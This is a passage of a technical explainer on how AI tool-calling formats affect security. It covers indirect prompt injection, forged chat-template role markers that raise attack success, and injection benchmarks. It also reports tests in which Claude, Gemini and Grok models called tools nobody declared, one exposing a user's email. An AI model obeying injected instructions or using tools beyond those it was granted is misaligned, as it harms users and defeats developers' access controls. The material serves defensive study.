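# How differences between AI tool-calling formats affect security

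## How a tool call travels from the model to the program that runs it

A tool call is a language model's request that software run a named function with given arguments. Language models by themselves only produce text, but tool calls let them search the web, query a database, edit files or send email. Most AI agents are models that make tool calls in a loop until a task is done. Tool calls have no single standard format. Companies that sell access to models have their own formats, and so do coding agents and families of open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download). The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol through which AI applications discover and call tools on separate servers, adds another.

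The differences between tool-calling formats, which can look like punctuation, affect security because an agent reads a lot of text that its user didn't write, such as web pages, incoming email, shared documents and the output of other programs. When the agent can also call programs that delete files or move money, the system has to keep control (text or structure that decides what the system does) separate from data (content that the system should only read). Formats differ in where they separate the two and in how strongly they enforce the separation.

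### The loop, step by step

For example, an application might have a single tool, `read_file`, which takes one argument, `path`, and returns the contents of the file at that path. When a user asks for a summary of report.txt, the model has to produce a call to `read_file` with `path` set to `"report.txt"`. Every tool-calling format can express this call, but the call looks different from one format to another.

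Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026), in *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, trace the path of a call through the software around a model. It starts with a declaration. The application gives the tool a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which is the machine-readable description of the tool's arguments. Schemas are usually in JSON Schema. JSON is a plain-text notation for structured data, made of named fields whose values are strings, numbers, lists or further objects, and JSON Schema uses the same notation to state which fields an object may have and of what type. A declaration of `read_file` might look like this:

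```json
{
  "name": "read_file",
  "description": "Return the contents of a text file.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "path": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["path"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The last setting is easy to overlook. Without it, the schema accepts objects that carry extra fields nobody declared.

The application sends the declaration along with the user's message, and the model receives both as text. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, OpenAI's service inserts the declarations into the system message (the standing instructions at the head of a conversation) in a syntax that OpenAI has trained its models on. The model therefore reads each tool's description, which can affect security when a stranger wrote it.

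The model answers by writing the call piece by piece, as it writes anything else. It can act only by writing. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own". A tool-call parser then finds the call in the model's output and turns it into structured data, here the name `read_file` and the arguments `{"path": "report.txt"}`. With a hosted model, the provider's servers do the parsing. People who run an open-weight model on their own machines use an inference server, often vLLM, to parse the calls.

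Several more programs may handle the call after that. A gateway forwards calls between model, agent and tools, and often translates one provider's format into another's. The client library and the agent framework parse the arguments again and often check them against the schema. A guard, which can be a policy engine, a filter that looks for confidential data, or a person who approves calls, decides whether the call may run. For `read_file`, a sensible guard would check that `path` lies inside a folder the user has opened to the agent. The executor then runs the call, in this case by opening the file. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz observe that such defences assume the call the guard checks is the call that runs. This assumption can fail because each program on the way may read the same bytes with a different parser.

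Most tools run in the application's own code, but Anthropic runs a few, such as web search, on its servers. Those calls usually run in a loop that finishes before the response reaches the developer. When that happens, the developer's checks run too late to block a call, so the application has to rely on Anthropic's checks.

The application adds the file's contents to the conversation as text, with an identifier that links them to the call, and sends the whole history (request, call and result) to the model again. The model's input now includes text chosen by whoever wrote report.txt. The model then writes its summary or makes another call.

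### One sequence of tokens

A model's input is a single sequence of tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, with a number in the model's vocabulary. The model works by adding a likely next token to the sequence. Conversations have turns and speakers, so software must first convert the list of messages into one sequence, using a model-specific pattern called a chat template.

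Templates can differ even between models built on the same base model. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* documentation compares two such models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B. Mistral-7B-Instruct's template puts each user message between an opening and a closing instruction marker, while Zephyr-7B's labels every turn with the speaker's role. Hugging Face warns that models like these perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. If the template leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

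Many markers are reserved tokens, vocabulary entries used only to mark structure, such as the start of a turn or of a tool result. Each reserved token has its own number, so a format can in principle distinguish a real marker from text that looks like one. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, relays a warning from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that this distinction often fails. In Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, the marker for the assistant's turn is token 32001. If software encodes the same characters in untrusted text as six ordinary tokens, the model receives no marker there. In Willison's test, though, the tokenizer (the program that converts text to tokens) returned 32001 for the typed characters unless he turned on a setting that Hugging Face had added in August 2023.

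Correct encoding keeps an outsider from writing a genuine marker, but evidence suggests that models give even genuine markers little weight. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes tests using probes, simple classifiers that read from a model's internal activity which role it assigns to each token. The researchers trained the probes on identical web text inside different role tags, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. In a conversation about gardening, the probes identified passages of the model's own reasoning as reasoning with 85% probability under the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the entire conversation was wrapped in user tags. The model assigned the role mostly by the style of the text. Probe readings are not a direct measure of behaviour, but they correlated with it. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent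 leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes found the least role confusion to 70% where they found the most.

### How a database keeps the two apart

Databases once had a similar problem. In SQL injection, a program pastes a visitor's text into a command in SQL, the language of database queries, and part of the text runs as a command. Programmers have a dependable cure in the parameterised query. PostgreSQL's *Command Execution Functions*, the manual page for a popular database's programming interface, documents a function that takes the command and its values as separate arguments. The command contains a placeholder:

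```sql
SELECT contents FROM files WHERE path = $1
```

The value, `report.txt`, travels in a separate field from the command. The database parses the command and then compares the value with the `path` column. If the value contains quotation marks or SQL keywords, the database looks for a file with that name and finds none.

A language model does not separate instructions from data the way a database engine does. Inside a model there is "only ever 'next token'", as David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. He argues that the analogy between the two attacks therefore misleads engineers, and he thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

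Researchers have tried to build the missing channel that would separate data from instructions. A conventional model represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers, and uses the same embedding whether the token belongs to an instruction or to a document. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the embeddings of data tokens by a fixed amount, so the two kinds of token differ from the model's first layer. The application decides which tokens count as data, and no delimiter inside a document can change that. On a test of whether models obey instructions in the instruction slot and ignore them in the data slot, scores rose by 12 to 44 percentage points. The average success rate of injection attacks fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of attacks, and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. These tests used small models in single exchanges without tools. A 28% success rate for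 attacks is still much weaker protection than a parameterised query gives, because the model has to learn what the rotation means.

A tool-calling format has to protect two boundaries. The first is on input, where the model should not treat text from a file or web page as an instruction. The format can only label that text, and training may not make the model respect the label. The second is on output, where the software should not parse ordinary prose as a call, and the guard that checks a call should interpret it the same way as the executor that runs it. The output boundary is easier to protect because conventional software handles it and can follow exact rules.

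### Indirect prompt injection and its measurement

Indirect prompt injection attacks the inward boundary. Someone hides instructions in content that a model will read, such as a web page or a tool result, and the model acts on them. In David C's example, a recruiter's assistant scores CVs, and one candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the assistant to approve the application. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) makes the usual assumptions that the attacker cannot see the user's request or the agent's prompts and controls only what a tool returns. The paper reports that forged turn markers make such attacks considerably more effective.

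In the running example, report.txt would contain a passage addressed to the model, and the model would respond by calling another tool. That call can parse, fit its schema, and have the same syntax as a call the user wanted. A guard can still refuse it because of what it would do, and David C emphasizes fixed limits of this kind more than keeping malicious text away from the model.

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker achieved their goal. Many of the published figures come from two public test suites, which count different things.

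*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 test cases. Each case assumes that the agent has already made the right call for the user, gives it one poisoned result, and records what it does next. An attack succeeds if the agent calls the attacker's tool; if the aim is to steal data, the agent must also send the data off. The headline success rate excludes responses that the parser could not read, which complicates comparisons between formats because a model that often garbles its calls has more cases excluded. In an early comparison of formats, 23.6% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4 when it wrote its calls as labelled lines of text, and 6.6% succeeded against a version trained in function calling (the API feature that takes declared tools and returns calls as structured data). The two versions differed in training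 as well as format, so the gap cannot be attributed to format alone.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in simulated office, Slack, travel and banking environments. It has 97 user tasks and 629 security cases, each of which pairs a user task with an attacker's goal. The agent must choose its own tools over several steps, and it encounters the injection where an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as in an email body. Ordinary code then checks the state of the environment to see, for example, whether money was moved or a message was sent. *AgentDojo* doesn't use a second model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. It also reports utility, the share of user tasks the agent completes, with and without an attack, which helps identify agents that resist attacks by doing very little.

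AgentDojo has since grown to more than 900 pairings, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), and its results can be scored in different ways. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports a strict rate, which requires the attacker's action with the right arguments, and a relaxed rate, which also counts botched attempts. This distinction matters when comparing formats, because a malformed call may mean that the model obeyed the attacker but a parser or schema blocked the action.

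Scores from 2024 are out of date. In *AutoDojo* (2026), AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded less than 10% of the time against DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no defence. Adding a filter called PIGuard reduced that to zero but lowered utility by 35 points. New attacks generated by *AutoDojo* still got past the filter in 8.2% of cases, so a low score on the fixed test is weak evidence of security against an attacker who adapts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which people who adapted their attacks did succeed. They made 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models, and every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models do better still. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gives a success rate of 2.0% after fifteen attempts for Claude Opus 5,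 compared with 5.5% for its predecessor. The competition's rates are per attempt, so the 2.0% does not mean that Opus 5 is more vulnerable than Opus 4.5.

### Four families of format

Tool-calling formats fall into four broad families. Hosted function-calling APIs, such as those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, exchange structured data with the application and keep the template and the parser on the provider's side. With open-weight models, whoever runs the model also runs its chat template and parser, and the markers are public. Some developers instead invent their own text tags, instruct the model to write its calls between them, and have the application search the output for the tags. MCP connects the application to the tool servers, so a call may leave the model in one of the other formats and reach the program that runs it through MCP.

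Parameterised queries and reserved tokens differ in what marks the boundary between control and data, what enforces it, and whether an outsider's text can imitate the mark. In a parameterised query, a separate field marks the boundary, the database enforces it, and no string placed in the value can imitate it. With a reserved token, the token's number marks the boundary, and the tokenizer and the model's training both help enforce it. Whether outside text can imitate the mark depends on how carefully someone configured the tokenizer and how well the training worked.

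## Hosted function calling at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and calls to tools never declared

In hosted function calling, the provider handles the chat template and the parser, and the application receives only JSON. The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google APIs differ in how the arguments arrive, where the result goes, and how strictly they limit the model to the tools the application declared.

### The same call in three APIs

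OpenAI has two interfaces for function calling, Chat Completions and the newer Responses. OpenAI requires Responses for tool calls by recent models such as GPT-6 Astra. In both, the application puts its declarations in a field called `tools`. When the model calls `read_file`, the Responses API returns an item like this:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "call_id": "call_1",
  "name": "read_file",
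  "arguments": "{\"path\": \"report.txt\"}"
}
```

The value of `arguments` is a string containing JSON, so the application has to parse it to get the path. After running the function, the application sends back a `function_call_output` item that repeats the `call_id`.

Anthropic's API also has a `tools` field, but each schema sits under `input_schema`. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* documents the block that comes back:

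```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "toolu_1",
  "name": "read_file",
  "input": { "path": "report.txt" }
}
```

Here `input` is already an object, so the developer has no string to parse. The developer returns the file's contents in a `tool_result` block inside a `user` message. The API rejects the message if ordinary text comes before that block.

In Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API*, declarations go in the `functionDeclarations` list within `tools`. The call arrives as a `functionCall` with its arguments in an `args` object, and the application returns the result as a `functionResponse`, again in a `user` turn. Gemini 3 models attach an identifier to every call, which the application has to copy into the response. Google also has an Interactions API, which uses different names for the same parts. Another version of *Function calling with the Gemini API* shows calls in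 the Interactions API, and *Getting started with the Gemini Interactions API* shows how to return results.

| API | Arguments | Result | Identifier that links the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Responses | JSON string in `arguments` | `function_call_output` item | `call_id` |
| OpenAI Chat Completions | JSON string in `arguments` | message with the role `tool` | `tool_call_id` |
| Anthropic Messages | object in `input` | `tool_result` block in a `user` message | `tool_use_id` |
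| Gemini API | object in `args` | `functionResponse` in a `user` turn | `id` |
| Gemini Interactions | object in `arguments` | `function_result` step | `call_id` |

Anthropic and Google put the contents of report.txt, which a stranger may have written, in a message with the user's role, while OpenAI gives tool output its own role or type. OpenAI's arrangement may be safer, but the JSON is not enough to confirm this because it shows only what the application sends. Each provider then converts the conversation with a template that developers cannot see in full, so outsiders cannot tell from the JSON which markers surround the file's contents when the model reads them.

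According to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use*, the company trains Claude to treat instructions inside tool results as potentially untrusted third-party content. As a side effect, Claude may refuse to follow a developer's own instructions, or ask the user to confirm them, if they appear in a tool result. Anthropic advises developers to keep results to plain data and put instructions in a user turn after the result.

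### What the provider hides and what the developer must check

Anthropic's *Define tools* prints an outline of the system prompt that the API builds from the tool declarations. In it, Anthropic instructs Claude to write strings and other simple values as they are, and to use JSON for lists and objects. Anthropic also tells Claude that the output need not be valid XML and "is parsed with regular expressions" (patterns for searching text). So Claude writes the call in some other notation, and Anthropic's servers convert it into the `input` object that developers receive, using code that outsiders cannot inspect.

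This arrangement saves developers much work, and the parser is maintained by people who know the model's format. But developers have to rely on the provider's account of what the parser accepts, and they still have to do some checks themselves.

One precaution is to parse a call's input before comparing it. Anthropic warns that newer Claude models escape forward slashes and some other characters differently when they write JSON, and that developers should never match raw strings in a call's serialized input. For example, a guard that searched the raw text for the path of a forbidden folder might stop recognising it after a model upgrade. A guard that parsed the JSON first would get the same path as before.

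Developers also have to handle responses that contain several calls, check that `path` points to a file the user may read, and check that each call names a tool they offered. Sample code from OpenAI and Google does this last check by raising an error for an unknown function, although neither company presents it as a security measure.

### Constrained decoding

A provider can stop a model from writing some bad calls by using constrained decoding, which limits the tokens the model may produce so that its output must fit a schema. OpenAI and Anthropic call this strict mode when they apply it to tool calls.

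The provider first compiles the tool's schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every valid piece of text. The model then writes as usual: at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Before the software picks one, it works out which tokens could continue a valid call from the current position. If A is the set of those tokens and p(t) is the model's probability for token t, the software picks from a new distribution q:

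```text
q(t) = p(t) / (sum of p over A)    if t is in A
q(t) = 0                           otherwise
```

It adds the chosen token, moves to the next position in the grammar and repeats the calculation. In the running example, the grammar allows only the field name `path` after the opening brace and only a string after the colon. Inside the string it allows nearly any character. Once the string ends, it allows only the closing brace, because the schema forbids extra fields.

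The alternative is to let the model write freely, check the output and ask again if it fails. In an example from Microsoft (2026), an overnight job on 400,000 documents with a failure rate of 0.3% leaves 1,200 for someone to fix in the morning. Constrained decoding prevents almost all such failures.

The division in the formula can make an unlikely tool call likely. Suppose that a model has started a call and gives 98% of its probability to a function that doesn't exist, 1.5% to `read_file` and 0.5% to `send_email`. (This treats each name as a single token, for simplicity.) Strict mode removes the first option, which raises `read_file` to 75% and `send_email` to 25%. It can therefore turn a malformed call that would have failed into an unwanted but valid call to a real tool.

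Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists exceptions even to the guarantee about form. A refusal takes precedence over the schema. A response that reaches its length limit may stop in the middle of a call. Where a schema lists the permitted values of a string, Claude may return one with different capitalization. Anthropic's strict mode also rejects schemas that set limits on numerical values or string length, so the application itself has to enforce a rule such as a 100-dollar cap on payments.

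Strict mode does not check why the model made a call, so a call prompted by an instruction hidden in report.txt can still fit the schema. Anthropic tells developers that strict mode leaves them with "no need to validate and retry tool calls", which is right for type errors but would be bad advice about authorisation. The schema guarantee also does not cover what a gateway or client library does to the call after the response leaves the provider.

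Defaults for strict mode vary, so two applications with the same declarations can have different protection. OpenAI's Responses API tries to convert each schema to strict mode unless the developer opts out. If it can't, it uses ordinary calling and marks the tool `strict: false` in the response, where a developer may not look. In Chat Completions, strict mode is off by default. OpenAI also disables strict mode when a fine-tuned model (one that a customer has trained further) makes several calls in one turn. At Anthropic, developers turn on strict mode for each tool.

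Google's modes apply to the whole request instead. In `AUTO`, the default when an application declares only its own functions, Google does not promise that calls will follow the schema. `VALIDATED` and `ANY` ensure that they do. `VALIDATED` also lets the model answer in ordinary language, and is the default when the application combines its functions with Google's built-in tools or with structured outputs.

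### Free text instead of JSON

To send a program as a JSON string, a model has to escape every quotation mark, backslash and line break. OpenAI found that errors become more likely with long inputs, such as hundreds of lines of code. It therefore offers custom tools, which take a plain string instead of JSON. Its guide gives the example of a tool that runs whatever Python code the model writes.

With `read_file`, a guard can compare `path` with a list of permitted folders. A custom tool that accepts Python is harder to guard because it has no named fields, so the guard would have to work out what the program does. A JSON tool with a single field called `code` would present the same difficulty, so the free-text format isn't really at fault.

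Developers can narrow a custom tool by attaching a grammar, written either as a regular expression or in a notation called Lark. OpenAI then applies constrained decoding to the string itself. A custom version of `read_file` could accept only simple file names that end in `.txt`, a much tighter limit than a JSON schema that allows any string in `path`. OpenAI warns that a developer who divides free text across several rules will "lose control" of the boundaries, because the component that splits text into pieces always takes the longest match before the larger rules are applied.

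### Claude, Gemini and Grok call functions that nobody declared

Strict mode can also restrict a call's name, which matters because a model can call a function it was not given. Czapla (2026), in *The unauthorized tool call problem*, describes discovering this by accident in solveit, a programming environment where users choose which Python functions the model may call. Claude 4.5 called `add_msg`, a function he had not yet granted, and made up the parameters. Anthropic's API returned the call like any other, and the environment ran it, adding a new note to his document.

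The call could run because the client kept the list of declarations it sent to the model separate from its namespace, the table in which it looked up functions by name. If a client builds the namespace from the declarations, looking up an undeclared name fails. But claudette, the client library in Czapla's examples, also lets developers supply their own namespace, which is convenient when the functions are defined elsewhere, as in an interactive Python session or a client for an MCP server. That namespace may hold hundreds of functions when the developer has declared only one, and without a further check the model can call any of them.

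To demonstrate the problem, Czapla switched off the check that claudette's developers had since added. He declared one tool, which reads web pages, and got Claude Opus 4.6 to call another function that was in the namespace but undeclared. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the same, as did Claude Haiku 4.5 in about half of his attempts. Two Gemini 3 models and Grok 4.1 Fast also made undeclared calls, in examples Czapla describes as more artificial. He reached those models through the OpenRouter gateway, so neither the gateway nor the providers had stopped the calls.

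His most realistic test used GitHub's MCP server, which offers many tools. He declared only the tool that lists a project's issues. Claude Opus 4.6 called an undeclared tool that returns details of the user's account, and told him his email address.

Small changes in wording changed the behaviour. Adding an exclamation mark to a message that had worked made Claude decline politely, and changing the name of a code module in the same message made it comply again. Czapla writes that developers should see a refusal "virtually all the time". A developer who tries a few undeclared names and gets only refusals has therefore learned little about what the model will do with slightly different text. A successful call is also easy to miss because it raises no error.

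Czapla is concerned that undeclared calls can defeat a common defence against prompt injection. Simon Willison popularised the term "lethal trifecta" for a system that combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. Careful developers split these between agents, so that an agent that reads web pages has no tool for reading secrets. If the split exists only in the tool declarations and both agents share a namespace, one undeclared call can bypass it.

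Czapla's tests do not quite show an attack of this kind, because in each one his own side of the conversation introduced the missing function by name. He did not test whether an instruction hidden in a web page could have the same effect, and an outsider would also have to know or guess the name of a function in the namespace. Apart from the rough figure for Haiku, he gives no success rates. The tests show that the APIs passed on undeclared calls and that ordinary client code could run them, but not how often this would happen in practice.

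### How OpenAI's models behaved, and what strict mode cost at Anthropic

In the same test, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 never produced the undeclared name. Czapla attributes this to structured decoding, his term for constrained decoding, which OpenAI usually enables. The model instead made pointless calls to the permitted web reader. In one run it supplied an empty address, and in another it fetched a placeholder website repeatedly until it used up its allowance of calls. One would expect such calls from a decoder that removes the model's preferred name and divides the probability among the remaining names.

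Czapla credits OpenAI with fixing the problem by turning structured outputs on by default. OpenAI's current guide supports this for Responses, where strict mode is the default if the schema allows it, but not for Chat Completions. According to the guide, strict mode makes calls follow the function's schema, but the guide contains no separate guarantee that the function's name will be one of the declared tools.

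He then tried strict mode at Anthropic, where the feature was still in beta, and ran into one limit after another:

- With a single strict tool, the first request took about half a minute longer while Anthropic compiled the grammar, and he paid this cost again whenever he changed the tools.
- With 100 tools, the API refused because they had 80 optional parameters between them and the limit was 24.
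- After he made every parameter required, it refused because the limit was 20 strict tools.
- With 20 tools, it refused because the compiled grammar was too large.
- With 15 tools the request succeeded, after a minute of compilation, and the model took twice as long to respond.

Czapla suspects that the trouble comes from Claude's native format, which was not originally JSON. The limits most affect agents connected to several MCP servers, which can easily have more than 20 tools. Those agents are also the most likely to have a large namespace.

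His own remedy is much cheaper. The provider, or failing that the client, compares the name in each call with the declared list. If the name is missing from the list, he suggests that the provider blank it out and leave the client to handle the error. The client's version can be equally short:

```python
if call.name not in allowed_tools:
    result = "Error: unknown tool"
else:
    result = allowed_tools[call.name](**call.input)
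```

The lookup uses only `allowed_tools`. The developers of claudette and two related libraries, cosette and lisette, fixed each library with a few lines of code. When Czapla ran Sonnet 4.5 through lisette with the check in place, the library returned an error instead of a result, and the model responded with an apology and a question about how else it could get access.

### What the providers have changed

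Czapla reported the problem to Anthropic, Google, xAI and OpenRouter, and his post records no reply from any of them. The documentation shows some changes since then, mostly to who can use strict mode.

In November 2025, an earlier version of Anthropic's *Structured outputs* described strict tool use as a public beta for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic already promised to validate tool names as well as inputs, so the feature predates the study. The beta had ended by November 2026. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* lists the feature as available for all models and guarantees that the name in a call "is always valid", meaning that it belongs to a tool that the developer provided or that Anthropic runs on its servers.

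Anthropic still allows 20 strict tools and 24 optional parameters per request. Its documentation now also lists a maximum of 16 parameters that can take more than one type and a 180-second timeout for compilation. According to the documentation, each optional parameter roughly doubles part of the grammar. Anthropic keeps a compiled grammar for 24 hours after its last use, so applications with a fixed set of tools avoid most of the compilation delay.

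Anthropic advises developers with more than 20 tools to make only the critical ones strict and to rely on Claude's "natural adherence" for simpler tools. This is sensible advice about malformed arguments, but its implications for tool names are less clear. The examples in Anthropic's strict-mode guide mark every tool as strict, and the guide doesn't cover whether the promise about names holds when a request mixes strict and ordinary tools. Anthropic's toolsets for operating a computer or a browser do not accept strict mode.

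Anthropic's guides to defining tools, handling calls and troubleshooting mention no check of tool names for ordinary calls. Anthropic still says that the default setting, `auto`, "allows Claude to determine whether to call any provided tools", which is almost the same wording that Czapla found misleading. The troubleshooting guide has entries for invented parameters and for values outside the permitted set, but none for calls to a tool that was never declared.

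Google takes a similar position in its June 2026 documentation. In `VALIDATED` mode, the model chooses from the declared functions, or from a shorter list if the developer supplies one. Google makes no such promise for `AUTO`. Both companies have released newer models since Czapla's tests, and those models may make fewer undeclared calls, but a developer cannot rely on better model behaviour as they would on a check in code.

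### Where the check belongs

Czapla argues that providers should validate tool names before returning a call. He writes that when an API documents that a model can call the tools it was given, developers expect the provider to enforce this. The provider can check each name against the list of tools already in the request, which would protect every client, including those whose developers don't know about the problem. Jeremy Howard, who designed claudette, calls this change "a clear and simple win" for safety.

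One argument for checking calls in the client is that the provider can see which tools an application declared, but not which records a particular user may open. Microsoft's *LLM Prompt Injection Considerations With Tool Use* (2024) describes an assistant that searches a user's transactions. In the first design, the tool's schema includes a `user_id`, which the model fills in. A user who types someone else's number may then see that person's transactions, even though the call is valid. Microsoft's engineers removed `user_id` from the schema and had the application take it from the login session. They also recommend passing the user's own identity to the service behind the tool, so that it can refuse requests for other people's data.

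Quarkslab's *Agentic AI the confused deputy problem* reaches the same conclusion from a medical example, in which a page contains hidden text requesting another patient's history from the agent. The fix is a few lines of code inside the tool that compare the requested patient with the logged-in user. OpenAI's related advice, meant to improve accuracy, is that developers shouldn't make the model fill in arguments the application already knows.

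Even when a client checks only tool names, the list declared to the provider can be the wrong one to check against. OpenAI's `allowed_tools` setting lets an application declare many tools but permit only some of them in a given request, because a stable list makes repeated requests cheaper. The client then has to check calls against the shorter list of permitted tools. Czapla expects a similar problem with tool search, in which a model finds tools as it needs them. Developers may be tempted to treat a search result as permission to call the tool, and he thinks this will work often enough that they may not notice when it fails.

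Every application therefore needs the client's check. It runs closest to the executor, can take account of the user, and works the same way whichever provider supplied the call. But that does little to justify providers leaving names unchecked. Comparing a name with the list of declared tools needs no grammar, compilation or 20-tool limit, and it would catch mistakes in applications whose developers assumed that someone else was checking.

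## Open-weight chat templates and forged role markers

The makers of open-weight models also publish their chat templates. A stranger who writes part of report.txt can therefore look up the exact characters that open a user's turn in Qwen or Llama and type them into the file. The effect depends on whether the tokenizer converts those characters into a real marker and on how the model identifies the speaker.

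### How model families mark turns, calls and results

Alibaba's Qwen models use ChatML, a convention that began at OpenAI. One reserved token opens a turn and another closes it, and the speaker's role follows the opening token as an ordinary word. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (Deng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen's other markers, including separate pairs of tags around tool calls, tool results and the model's reasoning. In the ChatML example in Volcengine's *ChatML vs Harmony*, the tool result sits inside a user turn. That puts the contents of report.txt under the user's role, as Anthropic's and Google's JSON does, and only the inner tags show that someone else wrote them.

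Meta's Llama 3 puts the role name between two markers and ends each turn with a third, as Zhu, Xiang and colleagues describe in *MetaBreak* (2025). GLM-4.5 builds the role into the marker, so system and user turns open with different tokens. DeepSeek writes its tool markers with full-width vertical bars, a character from East Asian typesetting.

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models use a newer format called harmony, which divides a model's output into three channels: analysis for reasoning, commentary for calls to the developer's functions, and final for the answer. Every message must include its channel, and the header of a tool call also includes the name of the function that should receive it. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss will not work correctly in any other format.

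### When typed text becomes a reserved token

As with Phi-3-mini's marker, a marker typed by an outsider can reach a Qwen model as one reserved token or as several subwords, the word fragments that make up ordinary text. Whoever runs the tokenizer, not the attacker, determines which. The server's logs show the same string either way.

Many systems turn forged markers into reserved tokens because they first assemble the whole conversation as one string. The template writes the genuine markers into that string as text, and the tokenizer then has to turn them into reserved tokens. The string doesn't record which markers came from the template and which came from report.txt. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested six markers on version 0.11.0 of the inference server vLLM. All six became reserved tokens, both inside a user's message and inside a tool result.

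The `split_special_tokens` option in Hugging Face's tokenizers prevents this, but it is off by default. OpenAI's tokenizer library, tiktoken, can instead reject any text that contains a marker.

The French company Mistral avoids encoding the whole conversation as a single string. According to Mistral's *Control Tokens*, the company's first tokenizer encoded instruction markers as ordinary text, so users could type them and break the template. Later versions come about as close to a parameterised query as a chat template does. They encode each message separately, then insert the markers between messages directly as token numbers. The markers never pass through the tokenizer as text, so nothing a user types can produce one.

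The protection depends on the software as much as on the model. According to Mistral, its own library converts a request directly into token numbers, while Hugging Face's transformers library produces a string first. Someone who runs a Mistral model with requests formatted as strings again has to rely on tokenizer settings for protection.

### What forged markers add to an attack

*ChatInject*, by Chang and colleagues, measures how much forged markers help an attacker. Its baseline is an ordinary injection, a plain-text instruction with an attention-grabbing opening. The paper compares this with the same text surrounded by copies of the target model's own markers, which make part of a tool result look like a new system message followed by a new user message.

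They tested nine models, and their headline averages cover the six open-weight ones. Average attack success rose from 15.13% to 45.90% on InjecAgent and from 5.18% to 32.05% on AgentDojo. The averages hide large differences between models, shown here as attack success rates in per cent:

| Model | InjecAgent, plain text | InjecAgent, forged markers | AgentDojo, plain text | AgentDojo, forged markers |
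|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 8.5 | 39.4 | 17.5 | 54.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0 | 14.2 | 0.3 | 51.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.1 | 79.4 | 1.0 | 17.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0 | 57.3 | 0.3 | 20.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 5.9 | 29.3 |
| Grok-2 | 16.5 | 17.7 | 6.1 | 19.3 |

On InjecAgent, GLM-4.5 followed none of the plain-text injections but more than half of those with forged role markers. A good score against plain text is therefore a poor guide to how a model handles forged copies of its own markers. The attack worked even better when the markers enclosed an invented conversation in which the user and the assistant had already discussed the attacker's request. Its average success rate on InjecAgent then reached 52.33%.

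Forged role markers raised attack success against Grok-2 by only 1.2 points on InjecAgent. Chang and colleagues attribute this to its template, which has little more than a light separator between turns. A copy of a weak delimiter gives the text around it little authority, so the model's response probably depends on what the text says. This seems plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because forging the same template raised attack success by 13.2 points on AgentDojo. The small increase on InjecAgent also isn't a reason to prefer weak delimiters, since Grok-2 followed more plain injections on that benchmark than any other model tested except Llama 4.

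Role markers copied from one model family can also work on another. Chang and colleagues measured how similar templates were by turning each one's role markers into an embedding and comparing the embeddings' directions. Attacks transferred better between models with more similar templates. Qwen3 and Kimi K2 have similar templates, and on AgentDojo, attacks using Kimi K2's markers succeeded against Qwen3 in 47.0% of cases, compared with 54.8% for attacks using Qwen3's own. Attacks using Grok-2's dissimilar markers succeeded in 19.2% of cases, barely more than plain-text attacks. On InjecAgent, attacks using another model's markers often did worse than attacks with no markers.

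Keeping a template secret offers limited protection. Attack success against GPT-4o, whose template is private, rose from 6.4% to 40.1% on AgentDojo with markers from gpt-oss. It rose from 8.2% to 37.0% against Grok-3 with markers from Grok-2, but only from 8.2% to 10.3% against Gemini 2.5 Pro with markers from Gemma, Google's open-weight family. Companies appear to reuse their template conventions, so attackers can learn a good deal about a closed model's template from the same company's open models.

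Even with defences that add text to the prompt, such as a warning about injections or a repeat of the user's request, forged markers succeeded more often than plain injections did with no defence. Separate detectors lowered attack success, but they discarded the entire tool result whenever they flagged something in it, so the agents completed far fewer of their users' tasks.

### Same bytes, different tokens

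A forged marker brings two things with it, its text and, if the tokenizer allows, its reserved token. *ChatInject* varied both together. Zhan and colleagues separated them by keeping every byte of the prompt the same and changing only the encoding. They used InjecAgent, whose lead author is a different Zhan, and prepared three versions of each case:

- Reserved: the forged markers reach the model as reserved tokens.
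- Split: the same markers reach it as ordinary subwords.
- Matched: the markers stay reserved, but the tokenizer breaks some ordinary words in the tool result into extra pieces, until the prompt has exactly as many tokens as the split version.

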